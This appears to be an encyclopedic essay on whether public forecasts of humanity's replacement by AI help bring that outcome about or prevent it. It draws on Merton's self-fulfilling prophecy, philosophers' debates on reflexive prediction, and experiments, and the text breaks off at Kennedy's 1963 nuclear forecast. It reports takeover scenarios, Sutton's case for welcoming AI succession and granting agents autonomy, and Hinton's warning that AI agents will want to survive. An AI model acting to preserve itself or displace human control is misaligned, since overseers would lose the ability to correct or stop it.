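# Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts of humanity's replacement by AI

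## What is being forecast, and by whom

A forecast of humanity's replacement by AI is a prediction that AI systems will take over from humans as the agents that control the future. Such forecasts are older than the electronic computer. Like predictions of bank runs or election results, they may help to bring about or prevent what they predict, because people hear them and can influence the outcome. Economists and sociologists have studied that possibility in markets and elections for most of a century.

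Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and a Turing Award winner, told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that "succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable". His argument had four steps. First, no government or organisation gives humanity a unified point of view, and there is no consensus about how to run the world. Second, researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works. Third, they will go beyond the human level to superintelligence. Fourth, over time the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

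By stating this forecast publicly, Sutton could affect whether it comes true. His first step is a claim about human politics. An official alarmed by it might start work on the missing agreement, which would make the forecast less likely, while one who decided that agreement was hopeless might drop plans for a treaty, which would make it more likely. Only the last step is about intelligence as such. The two before it, like the first, depend on people, since researchers have to keep working and someone has to keep paying them.

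### What counts as replacement

Replacement means that AI systems take humanity's place as the agents that control the future, whether or not humans also die out. Humans might live on under machine rule, for example. Extinction could also happen without replacement, if someone used an AI system to design a pathogen that killed everyone and left no AI in charge. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) treats gradual obsolescence as a more likely route than direct destruction, and that would be replacement without violence.

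Losing jobs to machines is different from humanity being replaced. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) uses the label "replacement doctrine" for the view that AI will take over some or most of the tasks people now do, while the existing economic and geopolitical order stays roughly as it is. People who lose their jobs still control the future if they decide, through their governments, what the machines are for. The paper's "extinction doctrine" is much closer to humanity's replacement, since it describes humanity losing control of superintelligent systems and ending up extinct or permanently disempowered.

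Sutton's forecast is a little broader than replacement, because it also comes true if the successors are humans with AI enhancements. The definition does not settle the hard question of whether such people would count as humanity or as its replacement.

Many writers call the outcome "succession", a word that tends to imply approval. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), the philosopher Émile Torres quotes a definition by the Vox journalist Sigal Samuel, on which successionists think that AI is our rightful heir and that it is wrong to suppress it or even to align it with human values. Torres dislikes the term because it draws attention away from a larger group in Silicon Valley who also want posthumans to take over, provided that the posthumans are transformed versions of us. Both are views about what ought to happen, which are separate from forecasts, since a person can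 dread a replacement they expect or hope for one they doubt will ever come.

People might build human-level AI and keep control of it, so a forecast of human-level AI is not a forecast of replacement. Even for human-level AI, which would come first, experts' dates spread over decades. In early 2026, The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the AI 2027 scenario project, had moved his prediction to "around 2030". Richard Sutton has given only even odds by 2040, according to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*.

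### Three kinds of statement

People who forecast replacement make three rather different statements, sometimes within a page of each other.

- "It will happen whatever we do." This is an inevitability claim.
- "It will happen unless we act." This is a warning. It belongs to the family of conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if a stated condition holds (here, that nobody does anything).
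- "It has probability p." This is a probability forecast, and it often comes with a date.

A little notation shows how they differ. Write R for replacement and a for a course of action open to humanity. An inevitability claim puts P(R | a), the probability of replacement given that action, close to 1 for every a. A warning puts it high if people carry on as they are and much lower for at least one alternative. A probability forecast averages over what people might do:

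P(R) = Σ P(a) × P(R | a)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that replacement has a 90% chance without an international treaty and a 10% chance with one, and that the forecaster gives the treaty a 25% chance. The forecast is then 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%. A listener who hears only "70%" cannot tell how much difference a treaty would make, or that the figure includes a guess about what people will do, possibly including the listener. If the announcement frightens governments enough to raise the treaty's chance to 50%, the chance of replacement also falls to 50%, so publishing the forecast has made it wrong even though the arithmetic was correct.

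If humanity's replacement by AI is inevitable, announcing this cannot affect whether it happens, because nothing people do in response can change the outcome. Evidence that such announcements change the odds of replacement would therefore be evidence against the claim that it is inevitable. A false claim of inevitability could still lead to replacement if enough people believed it and stopped trying to prevent the outcome. The forecaster would still have been wrong, because replacement would have depended on what people did.

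"Inevitable" is often used in a weaker sense, to mean that people will never take the action that would stop the outcome. In *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'* (2026), an extract from his book on AI, the biophysicist Gregory Stock lists precautions that researchers have urged, including slowing development and keeping AI systems off outside networks. He writes that these measures "will obviously never happen", since AI companies compete on speed with hundreds of billions of dollars behind them. He may be right, but this is a prediction about people, some of whom can read it, and it does not show that the measures would fail if anyone tried them. Sutton's first step, that humanity has no unified point of view, is the same kind of prediction.

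### Private and public forecasts

A forecast is private if the people it concerns never hear of it, such as a number in a sealed envelope, and public if the forecaster announces it to people whose actions affect the outcome.

Astronomers expect Halley's comet to return in 2061, and it will arrive on the same day whether they publish the date, keep it secret or announce the wrong year. Announcing the date may increase telescope sales and hotel bookings, but it does not change the orbit. Claiming that humanity's replacement by AI is inevitable amounts to claiming that it, too, will happen regardless of what anyone forecasts.

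To test whether a forecast affects what it predicts, one would compare two worlds that are alike except that the forecast reaches its audience in only one of them. If the chance of the event differs between them, the forecast is reflexive. It is self-fulfilling, a term the sociologist Robert Merton made famous, when people's belief in it makes the event more likely, and self-defeating when their belief makes the event less likely. Nobody can run this comparison for humanity's replacement, which has not happened and is unlikely to happen more than once. Evidence has to come from smaller events and from how people respond to the forecasts they hear.

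A forecast is public in this sense only if it reaches people with some influence over machines. A letter in a newspaper with a large circulation is close to private if none of those people read it. So it matters who was paying attention when each of the well-known forecasts of replacement appeared.

### From Butler to Sutton

In *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863), a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, the English writer Samuel Butler applied the new theory of evolution to levers, clocks and steam engines. He described machines as a new kingdom of life, shaped by their usefulness to humans as animals are shaped by natural selection. He predicted that machines would replace humans as the dominant beings on earth, writing that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". Humans would become to the machines what horses and dogs are to humans, and would probably be better off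 for it. He thought this outcome was "simply a question of time".

Until its last paragraph, Butler's letter makes a cheerful inevitability claim. It then calls for immediate war to the death against every machine, which makes sense only if the outcome is still open. Butler added that if such a war was impossible, this would prove that our servitude had already begun. The letter is partly a joke (a footnote identifies a rudimentary organ on the bowl of a tobacco pipe), and it is hard to tell how much of the fear was real. His readers, in a young colonial town, also had little say over the future of machinery.

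Alan Turing applied Butler's idea to actual computers in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a presentation for a BBC radio discussion programme. He expected machines to take control at some stage after people had built ones that could think, and he cited Butler's novel *Erewhon*. His forecast depended on people building such machines, but he did not urge them to stop. He was more guarded in *Can Digital Computers Think?* (1951), a talk that BBC radio broadcast on 15 May and again on 3 July. He said that a thinking machine might think better than we do, "and then where should we be?" Even if we could still switch it off, he said, we would feel humbled as a species. He compared the danger to the possibility that pigs or rats might one day supersede us, but judged the danger from machines much closer and said that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the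 next thousand years.

That is a loose probability forecast, with a date but no number. Turing granted that the prospect could cause anxiety, but *Can Digital Computers Think?* lists that anxiety among the irrational grounds for denying that machines could think. The paper ends with the hope that trying to build a thinking machine will teach us how we think. Turing did not welcome the outcome or propose doing anything about it.

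The roboticist Hans Moravec, in *Mind Children* (1988), expected machines to reach human equivalence within forty years. He described a future in which the human race has lost its place to "its own artificial progeny". The turning point comes when machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help, because human culture can then pass from one generation of machines to the next without human biology. Moravec made this forecast without conditions, writing that it would happen "sooner or later". *Superhumanism* (1995), Platt's interview with him for Wired magazine, presented him as seeing the outcome as both inevitable and desirable. In the interview, which is included in Elon University's collection of predictions, Moravec said that robots would no more mean our extinction than children mean the extinction of their parents. Yet *Mind Children* also appeals to human choice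 and argues for this future as a goal, which is odd if it will happen anyway. Moravec wrote that evolution is blind, but that people now have partial sight and can use it to guide what comes next.

In March 1993, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge spoke at a symposium co-sponsored by a NASA research centre. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He allowed that it might never come, because the brain might turn out to be far more powerful than the computers of the day suggested. But he did not think people could choose to prevent it, writing that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He argued that progress would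 continue even if every government understood and feared the threat, because each advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a ban merely ensures that someone else gets there first.

Vinge argued that competition between people made the end of the human era inevitable. A ban would prevent it if all the competitors complied, so his argument depends on a forecast that they would not. He had mixed feelings about the prospect. He thought that human extinction was possible, and perhaps not the worst possibility, and admitted that he would prefer to view these events from a thousand years away. But he also wrote that "we are the initiators", free to set the initial conditions even if we cannot prevent the event, so he left open how well the human era would end.

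Sutton brought the forecast to AI industry conferences. Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that Sutton argued at a University of Toronto event in June 2023 that it may be desirable, and even necessary, to grant autonomy to advanced AI agents one day. On 7 July 2023 he gave a keynote titled "AI Succession" at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to a copy of his list of talks on the blog fishpoint. In his four-step argument of 2025, Sutton claims that the outcome is inevitable. He also welcomes it, and encouraged Patel's audience to think positively about it and be proud of it. Like Vinge, he allowed for better and worse versions. It seemed to him that we can choose whether to regard the successors as offspring to celebrate or as strangers to dread.

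### Recent statements

Sutton made the case again in *The future of AI* (2026), the abstract of a talk in Los Angeles on 10 February 2026. It presents AI as an inevitable stage in the history of the universe and concludes that it "should be embraced with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". That conclusion needs a further argument, since people do not usually embrace everything they cannot avoid. The abstract also advises against fear-based centralised control of AI. The first premise of Sutton's 2025 argument was that humanity has no unified point of view, and listeners who take his advice will help to keep that premise true. His forecast and his advice are therefore not independent, though this does not make him insincere, and he has separate reasons for preferring decentralised cooperation.

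Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, feared the replacement by AI that Sutton had welcomed. In July 2025, two years after Sutton's keynote at the World AI Conference, Hinton gave a speech there titled "Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?" He said that AI agents will want to survive and to achieve the goals we assign to them. Jin and Qian reported the speech as a warning in *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC* (2025).

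By the autumn of 2026 such forecasts had reached people well outside the field. *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (Brown, 2026), a news report on the website of a Florida television station, relayed the view of people in the AI industry that AI could exterminate humanity within the decade. The word "could" leaves the probability unstated, so a reader might take it to mean one chance in a thousand or one in two. On 5 October Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader" (a bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main system). *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reproduces the post, which had more than five million views, and notes that many readers took it to mean that AI should replace our species. The post states only a standard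 of success, with no probability or condition, but readers may well infer a forecast from it.

Few people openly advocate replacing humanity with AI, though Shapiro, who used to agree with them, says in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026) that their number is growing. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) raises the possibility that such an ideology spreads and humanity gives up setting its own goals. Replacement would then happen partly by consent, and people might consent more readily if they believed they could not stop it.

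How do forecasts of replacement affect the chance of replacement once people hear them? What does an honest forecaster owe the public if publishing a forecast may change that chance?

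## What makes a forecast self-fulfilling

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), Robert Merton coined the term for a "false definition of the situation" that leads people to behave in a new way that "makes the originally false conception come true".

His main illustration was an imaginary bank in 1932. The Last National Bank is financially sound when a rumour spreads one Wednesday that it is insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their savings, and the queue worries others, who join it. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once, so the bank fails, and the rumour, which was false when it started, becomes true.

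Merton also described two nations whose representatives believe that war between them is "inevitable". They grow apart, and each answers what it sees as an offensive move with a defensive one. Stocks of weapons, raw materials and soldiers grow until the expectation of war helps to cause a war, even if nobody wants it. This is the closest of Merton's examples to a forecast of humanity's replacement, because the harmful belief is that the outcome is inevitable.

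Merton wrote that the prophet will cite what happened as proof that he was right from the start, and he called the result a "reign of error". Whoever started the rumour about the bank can point to its locked doors. Only someone who knows that the bank was solvent on Wednesday morning can rebut this, and Merton knew it because his example was hypothetical.

Merton's main subject was racial prejudice in the United States, where he had to argue from evidence. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions on the grounds that they were strikebreakers. Shut out of union jobs, thousands of Black workers went to work for employers whose staff were on strike, which seemed to prove the unionists right. Merton pointed out that Black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared from industries where unions had since admitted Black workers. This is close to comparing two worlds with different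 beliefs, although the industries that opened their unions may have differed in other ways too.

People must also believe the forecast. *The Political Flexibility of the Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Brandmayr, 2023) quotes Merton's later reaction to President Nixon, who hoped in 1971 that his optimistic economic forecast would become self-fulfilling. Merton wanted to tell him that a public figure's prophecy fulfills itself only if the prophet is widely credible.

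Brandmayr also describes a case in which people forecast their own failure. After the Supreme Court ruled against school segregation in 1954, the sociologist Lewis Killian surveyed officials for the attorney general of Florida. Over three-quarters of the police and other peace officers expected riots if schools desegregated, and half of them thought they could not contain the violence. Killian, citing Merton, warned that officers who expect to fail are less likely to try wholeheartedly. Florida used his report to argue for delaying desegregation, whereas Merton had wanted institutions to change in order to weaken the false belief. Killian's warning could also apply to officials who expect to fail at controlling AI, with the same choice between working around their pessimism and trying to remove its causes.

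### Biggs's test

Merton's definition is loose enough to cover a great deal of social life. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, narrowed it to a particular sequence of events, here with a teacher as X and a student as Y:

1. X believes that Y has some quality, such as great ability.
2. X therefore acts in a certain way, perhaps by giving Y harder material and more encouragement.
3. Because of what X did, Y comes to have that quality.

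Biggs added a second condition, that at least one of the people involved mistakes the order of cause and effect. The teacher and the student both think that the student was gifted all along and that the teacher noticed. This is a reasonable mistake, because beliefs usually follow facts. Most banks that people think insolvent are insolvent, and most students who impress their teachers have talent.

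Biggs determines which sequence has occurred by imagining a different belief with everything else unchanged. The teacher's belief helped to create the student's ability if the student would have done worse had the teacher thought them mediocre. If the student would have excelled anyway, the teacher had simply judged the student correctly.

In a bank run, the first withdrawals make the rumour that the bank is in trouble more plausible to people who had doubted it, and their withdrawals make it more plausible still. A belief that starts with a handful of people can therefore have large effects if others can see what they do.

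Biggs also replaced Merton's "false" belief with a "false or arbitrary" one, because there may be no fact for the belief to get wrong. Suppose police think an unruly crowd is violent and attack it, and the crowd fights back. It is hard to say whether the crowd was "really" violent or peaceable beforehand. But if the crowd would have gone home had the police held back, their belief was arbitrary, in the sense that a different belief would have led the crowd to act differently.

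Forecasts of replacement need this wider wording. If the outcome is still open, "AI will replace humanity" may be neither true nor false today, so Merton's definition would be hard to apply to it. His definition does fit the claim that replacement is inevitable, which is false if the outcome depends on whether people believe it.

### Similar cases that do not qualify

A forecast can be widely believed and come true without being self-fulfilling. Merton contrasted predictions of the return of Halley's comet, which don't affect its orbit, with the rumor of insolvency that ruined a bank. Similarly, if a bank has already lost its depositors' money, a run doesn't cause the insolvency, though it may make the bank close sooner.

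Conventions fail Biggs's second condition because the people who follow them understand why they persist. Each driver in Britain keeps left because the others do, so the expectation sustains itself. But British drivers know this is the reason, and they readily switch to the right in France.

Confirmation bias lacks the last step of the sequence, in which the expectation comes true. A teacher who expects a student to be brilliant may see brilliance in ordinary work, but the prophecy fulfils itself only if the student's work improves, not just the teacher's perception of it.

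Biggs also doubts one of Merton's own examples. Merton held that white Americans underfunded Black schools because they thought Black children were less intelligent, and that the children's poor schooling then seemed to confirm this belief. Biggs suspects that the belief was largely an excuse for hatred and fear. If white officials would have spent no more on Black schools even after changing their minds about intelligence, the belief did not cause the underfunding.

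*Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) discusses coma patients for whom doctors predict a poor outcome. The doctors withdraw life support because of the prediction, the patient dies, and the prediction comes true. Some of these patients would have died anyway and others might have recovered, but the record looks the same for both.

In *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine*, Mertens (2024) calls a prediction "transformative" if it changes the outcome and "operative" if it changes only how the outcome comes about. Both count as self-fulfilling on Mertens's definition, which requires that people find the prediction credible enough to use, that the patient's situation is sensitive to how they use it, and that the predicted outcome follows. An operative prediction fails Biggs's test because the patient would have died even if people had believed something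 else. The distinction would matter if people stopped resisting AI because they thought replacement was inevitable, and replacement followed. Their giving up would explain how it happened, but would not show that resistance would have prevented it.

A good track record doesn't rule out self-fulfilment either. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, observe that a run of true predictions seems to count in a predictor's favour even when nobody can explain the success. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen, in *Making a Murderer*, give an example from criminal justice. A risk score marks a defendant as likely to reoffend, and a court imprisons him partly for that reason. Prison then turns him towards further crime, so the score is correct because it helped put him there.

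### The philosophers' debate

Philosophers of science took up Merton's idea because it raised a problem for testing theories. If publishing a prediction can make it come true, its success may be weak evidence for the theory behind it. Philosophers called such predictions reflexive but disagreed about how to define them.

In 1963 Roger Buck proposed four conditions for calling a prediction reflexive, which *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) sets out and criticises. First, the prediction would have had a different truth value if its author had published it instead of keeping it private, or the reverse. Second, its being public or private was necessary for people to hold the relevant beliefs. Third, people believed the prediction and acted on it, or would have done so if they had heard it. Fourth, something about the publication or its effects was abnormal, or at least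 unexpected. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum disagreed with Buck on other matters, but his *Comments on Professor Roger Buck's Paper "Reflexive Predictions"* (1963) endorsed the idea behind the fourth condition, that calling a prediction reflexive assumes some normal situation for comparison. That situation is hard to identify for predictions of humanity's replacement, since people have been making them in public since Butler's letter of 1863.

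In 1973 George Romanos dropped the requirement of belief. He called a prediction reflexive if how someone formulated or spread it helped make it true or false. Harel objects with the case of a scholar who predicts how many articles will appear in certain open journals. The prediction would have been one too high, but the scholar publishes it as an article in one of those journals, which makes it correct. On Romanos's definition the prediction has fulfilled itself, even though nobody believed it or acted on it.

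Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, added probability to the analysis. He imagines an election in which Smith leads Jones by nine votes and ten undecided voters will each toss a coin. Smith will win unless all ten coins favour Jones, so his chance of winning is above 99.9%. An analyst then announces on television that Jones will win, and 18 people who had not planned to vote turn out for Jones, which raises Jones's chance to above 99.9%.

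The announcement makes the election result almost certain but does not guarantee it, since ten coins could still fall for Smith. Kopec therefore calls a prediction strongly reflexive if spreading it is enough to reverse its truth value, and weakly reflexive if spreading it changes the probability of the event. Almost no forecast about society could meet the strong standard. The weak standard is more useful, as long as it is combined with Buck's requirement that people believe the forecast.

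Kopec also worked out what a fulfilled prediction proves. Suppose that three voters, A, B and C, will choose between candidates X and Y by tossing coins. An analyst's theory is that A will vote for X, and the analyst predicts that X will win. If the theory is right, X wins unless B and C both vote for Y, which gives a probability of 3/4. If the theory is wrong, X needs both of them, which gives 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities measures how strongly X's victory supports the theory:

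P(X wins | theory true) / P(X wins | theory false) = (3/4) / (1/4) = 3

Now suppose the analyst announces the prediction and B, on hearing it, decides to vote for X. X is certain to win if the theory is right and has an even chance if it is wrong, so the ratio falls to 2. Other reactions from the voters can raise it to 4 or lower it to 3/4, and at 3/4 the prediction's success counts slightly against the theory. If the announcement guarantees the result, the ratio is 1 and the success is no evidence either way. This answers Merton's prophet. Sutton gave four reasons for expecting replacement, and if it came about because people believed him, it would be poor evidence that his reasons were sound.

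Merton said that self-fulfilling prophecies are peculiar to human affairs. Grünbaum challenged this in 1956 with the example of a guided missile. A computer predicts that the missile will miss its target and sends it new instructions, and the missile changes course and hits. He asked how this differed in principle from farmers who change their planting after reading a forecast of wheat prices. Buck replied that the missile obeys orders, whereas the farmers act on beliefs. Grünbaum answered that he had been criticizing Merton's account, not Buck's, and Buck concluded that the two had not been addressing each other's arguments.

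The economist Emile Grunberg returned to the missile two decades later in *Predictability and Reflexivity* (1986). He granted that fire-control systems obey natural laws, but pointed out that they are tools made by people, who obey natural laws too. How to treat a person's expectations and decisions remains in dispute. He concluded that reflexive public prediction is characteristic of the social sciences, at least as long as people set those sciences apart from the natural ones.

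Grunberg also distinguished two mechanisms that Merton had treated as one. People may react to a public prediction, as depositors do to a statement about their bank, or to the actions of those who believe it. The Black workers in Merton's union example reacted to their exclusion, and would have done so even if the unionists had never voiced a prediction. Forecasts of replacement might work in either way. Voters might hear that replacement is inevitable and give up on preventing it, or the head of an AI company might believe it and build accordingly, and everyone else would then react to the product.

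Harel replies to Grünbaum that only agents can react to a belief, and that humans are the only agents we know of that do. Other agents could in principle do so too, and Harel mentions advanced AI systems as a possibility.

### How large the effects are

Biggs reviewed the experiments in which researchers planted a belief and measured what followed. The researchers report the result as a difference between average outcomes, in standard deviations.

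| Who believes what | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in ordinary trials, who know they may be taking a placebo | Pain relief | 0.27 |
| People whom researchers have told that the placebo is an effective painkiller | Pain relief | 0.85 |
| Teachers who think that randomly chosen students have high potential | IQ test scores | 0.32 |
| Israeli army instructors who think that their trainees are promising | Trainees' performance | 0.86 |

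The two placebo figures come from different sets of studies, so the gap between them may have several causes. Biggs attributes it largely to informed consent, since patients who know they may be getting a dummy pill have less faith in it. He treats experimental results in general as a lower limit, because it is hard to make people believe something as firmly in a laboratory as they would outside it.

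The figure for teachers applies under the most favourable conditions, when researchers plant the expectation at the start of the school year. It means that 63% of the favoured students score above the midpoint of the others. Outside experiments, teachers' expectations are mostly accurate, which leaves less room for them to change how students perform. The effect also seems to fade over later years. Some students are affected much more than others. In data from Michigan schools, moving from a teacher's lowest expectation to the highest would raise an African American student's predicted mathematics grade from C to B+. These meta-analyses date from 1984 to 2002, and later ones may have revised the numbers.

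Bank runs, Merton's own example, are a weaker case of a self-fulfilling forecast than he supposed. Biggs reports that in the American panic of 1893, banks that suspended withdrawals and later reopened had looked no different beforehand from banks that escaped trouble, which suggests that runs did hit sound banks. But there is little evidence that runs often made sound banks fail. Banks that failed in the 1930s, including those in the Chicago panic of 1932 on which Merton based his story, were already in worse condition than those that survived. Solvent banks could survive because large depositors, who had better information, kept their money in. If forecasts of humanity's replacement by AI work similarly, public alarm or resignation may matter less than what a few well-informed governments and companies believe.

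A false belief can also lose its effect gradually. Biggs describes an experiment in which Salganik and Watts reversed the popularity rankings on a music website, so that the least downloaded songs appeared most popular. Downloads of the weakest songs rose and those of the best fell, but over time the very best songs climbed back up.

Most of this research concerns one person's belief about another person, or about a pill. *Forecasted economic change and the self-fulfilling prophecy in economic decision-making* (2017) is a closer parallel to a public forecast. It reports an experiment in which people inflated virtual balloons, taking more risk with each pump. Participants who read an optimistic economic forecast took more risks and those who read a pessimistic one took fewer, although the balloons were the same. The experiment shows that beliefs about the economy can change how people act,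 but not whether those actions would move an economy in the predicted direction.

### When people think an AI has predicted them

In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) ran four studies with 1,305 participants to see how people behave when they think an AI has predicted their choice. They adapted Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle from decision theory. Box A always holds $1. Box B holds $3 if the AI has predicted that the participant will take only Box B, and nothing if it has predicted that the participant will take both. The participant does not see the prediction and cannot change what is in the boxes, so taking both pays a dollar more whatever Box B holds. Someone who takes only Box B is acting as if the AI could predict their choice.

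In Study 1, 41 of 100 people left the dollar when they thought an AI had filled the box, compared with 26 of 100 when a random wheel had filled it. The gap was wider in Study 2, which had 601 participants. In that study, 45% left the dollar with the AI label alone and 42% did after a conversation with a chatbot, compared with 15.3% with a random device. Over the two studies, the odds of leaving the dollar were 3.39 times as high with the AI as with a random device. Participants had no information about the AI's accuracy, but those in Study 2 guessed that it would be right about 62% of the time.

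The 303 participants in Study 3 faced imaginary decisions with the same structure, such as whether to turn down a job interview after another employer had predicted whether they would accept it. They chose the equivalent of Box B alone in 10.6% of cases when there was no prediction, 26.7% when an AI made the prediction and 36.6% when a human expert did. The last figure is the most relevant to replacement, since human experts make most forecasts of it. However, nobody in these studies had to react to a forecast about the future of a species.

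In all of the studies, the researchers fixed the "predictions" in advance, so no AI predicted anything. Participants in the first three did not know what the prediction was, so they could not have chosen to conform to it. Like the balloon experiment, these studies show that a belief can change behaviour.

Only Study 4 tested whether the predictions came true more often as a result. Its 201 participants made the same choice five times and saw the prediction after each round. The AI always predicted Box B alone for half the participants and both boxes for the other half. Accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% although the predictions never changed, a result that Naito and Shirado describe as consistent with a self-fulfilling prophecy.

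The gain also has a more ordinary possible explanation. Most of it came from the group for whom the AI always predicted both boxes, so Box B was always empty for them. Anyone who chose it alone earned nothing and had a good reason to switch, whatever they thought of the AI. Even so, 30.6% of that group chose Box B alone in the last round, twice the share who did so with the random device in Study 2. If they were deferring to the AI, they made its prediction wrong by choosing only Box B.

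### Applying the test to replacement

Calling a forecast of replacement self-fulfilling is a claim about what would have happened if people had not believed it. Anyone who makes this claim has to say which people, and what they would have believed instead. A legislator who stops thinking that replacement is inevitable might decide that it can be avoided with great effort, or that it is science fiction. Only the first belief gives the legislator a reason to vote for controls on AI.

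The belief also has to affect what people do. An executive may say that someone will build superintelligence anyway, so it might as well be his company. If he would build it for the money even without that belief, the belief is an excuse. Biggs suspected that the officials who underfunded Black schools were also using their belief as an excuse.

For a forecast to be self-fulfilling, the actions of people who believe it must also affect the outcome. Vinge argued that a ban on dangerous AI would only ensure that someone else built it first. If he was right, legislators who gave up on a ban changed who built the machines but not whether humanity lost control to them, and the forecast was at most operative in Mertens's sense. Kopec's weaker standard requires only that the belief raised the probability of replacement. But a rise from 40% to 40.01% would meet that standard, so anyone who relies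 on it should say roughly how large the increase was.

Biggs also suggests asking whether the outcome would change if the people involved understood what was going on. Depositors in a run started by a false rumour might go home if they learned that their bank was sound. Two AI companies that race because each expects the other to race may already understand their position perfectly. If so, their race is more like driving on the left, which each driver does because the others do. Neither company has a mistake to correct, so they would need an agreement to stop.

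Harel objects to tests of this kind because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. He prefers to compare a theory's predictions before and after people reacted to it. That works for wheat prices, which economists forecast every year, but there could hardly be such a series for replacement. Researchers can still test parts of the chain. They could randomly assign people to read either that replacement is inevitable or that it will happen unless governments act, then measure their support for controls on AI. A difference would show that the wording affects what people are willing to do. A survey can't show whether the controls would prevent replacement.

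## What makes a forecast self-defeating, and how to judge a warning that worked

Merton mentioned the opposite of the self-fulfilling prophecy only in a footnote to his 1948 essay. He called it a "suicidal prophecy", one that changes people's behaviour so much that "it fails to be borne out".

Merton had already described how a prediction can defeat itself in *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936). His example was Karl Marx's prediction that wealth would collect in fewer hands while the masses grew poorer. Merton argued that socialist preaching made workers aware of how weak they were when each bargained alone. They then organised, and collective bargaining slowed, or perhaps stopped, the changes Marx had predicted.

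Merton presented this as only one consequence of socialist preaching and did not try to measure it. British workers had unions before Marx published anything, so some of the organising would have happened without him. Marx also wrote in the preface to *Capital* of tendencies that work with "iron necessity", but if unions could slow them, the necessity was weaker than he thought.

Merton's footnote covers only prophecies that fail, but a forecast can also partly defeat itself. A warning that cuts the risk of a disaster from 90% to 60% does this even if the disaster then happens and everyone concludes that nobody listened.

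Reassuring forecasts can also defeat themselves. The Unintended Consequences blog post *The Self-Defeating Prophecy (and How it Works)* quotes a March 2016 commentary on Donald Trump's campaign for the Republican nomination. According to the commentator, rival candidates and donors were so sure somebody would stop Trump that none of them bothered to.

### Jonah at Nineveh

In the Book of Jonah, God sends Jonah to Nineveh, where he announces that the city will fall in forty days. The king and his people fast and put on sackcloth, and God spares them. Jonah is furious. He complains that he had expected God to relent, which was why he had first tried to run away.

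Merton took the phrase "suicidal prophecy" from the Victorian logician John Venn, who also wrote about Jonah. In *Statistics as Applied to Human Action*, Venn argued that even a prophet with perfect foresight cannot safely announce what would have happened without the announcement, because the announcement gives people a new motive. Jonah's difficulty, in his view, has nothing to do with free will or with how well Jonah could see ahead. If Jonah had instead predicted that the people would repent and escape, they might never have repented. Venn thought that a forecaster could not avoid this by allowing for the reaction in advance, though economists later proved that a correct public forecast can exist under certain conditions.

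Venn's solution was to make the forecast conditional, so that it says the city will fall unless its people repent. That forecast is still true after they repent. Jonah stated no condition, but the king added one by telling his people that God might change his mind if they repented.

A fatalist in Nineveh would have had no reason to fast. Venn defined fatalism as the doctrine that events which partly depend on human action will happen whether people oppose or help them. He remarked that this is hard to state briefly without an obvious contradiction.

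### Heeded, wrong or overtaken by events

When a predicted disaster does not happen, people may have heeded the warning and prevented it. The warning may also have been wrong, in which case the disaster would not have happened even if people had ignored it. Or something unrelated to the warning may have prevented the disaster.

When people act on a warning and no disaster follows, the outcome is weak evidence about whether the warning was right, because an effective response makes disaster unlikely even if it was. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warning is as likely to be right as wrong. If it is right, disaster has a 90% chance when people do nothing and a 10% chance when they act. If it is wrong, the chance is 5% either way. When nobody acts and no disaster follows, the probability that the warning was right falls from 50% to about 10%. When people do act and no disaster follows,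 it falls only to about 49%.

Places that did not respond to a warning can provide better evidence of whether it was right. Before 2000, programmers warned that older computers would fail when the date changed. American organisations spent perhaps $100 billion on upgrades, according to Unintended Consequences, while many developing countries did little and still escaped chaos. This suggests that the worst predictions were wrong, but the comparison is imperfect because countries with fewer old computers had less to fix and could use software that companies had already repaired for richer customers.

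The ozone layer is an easier case because the mechanism is chemical. Scientists warned that certain industrial gases were destroying it, and governments agreed in the 1987 Montreal Protocol to phase them out. Chemists know how the gases break down ozone and can measure how much of them is in the air, so they can calculate how much ozone continued emissions would have destroyed. They still have to assume how much industry would have emitted without the protocol.

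Records of who decided what, and when, can show whether the warning caused the response. If officials chose their policy before they heard the warning, the warning deserves no credit for that policy, even if it was accurate.

The wording of the forecast also matters. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". When they did not, he suggested that his predictions might have helped to create the solution. According to the blog post, he may have been rationalising. Even if he was right about his influence, he had predicted that crash programmes would fail, so their success would prove him wrong. Likewise, anyone who calls replacement by AI inevitable cannot later defend the forecast by saying that it led people to prevent it.

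### Kennedy's 15 to 25 nuclear powers

In March 1963 four countries had nuclear weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. In *The President's News Conference*, President Kennedy (1963) said he saw a possibility that a president in the 1970s would face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear-armed nations.

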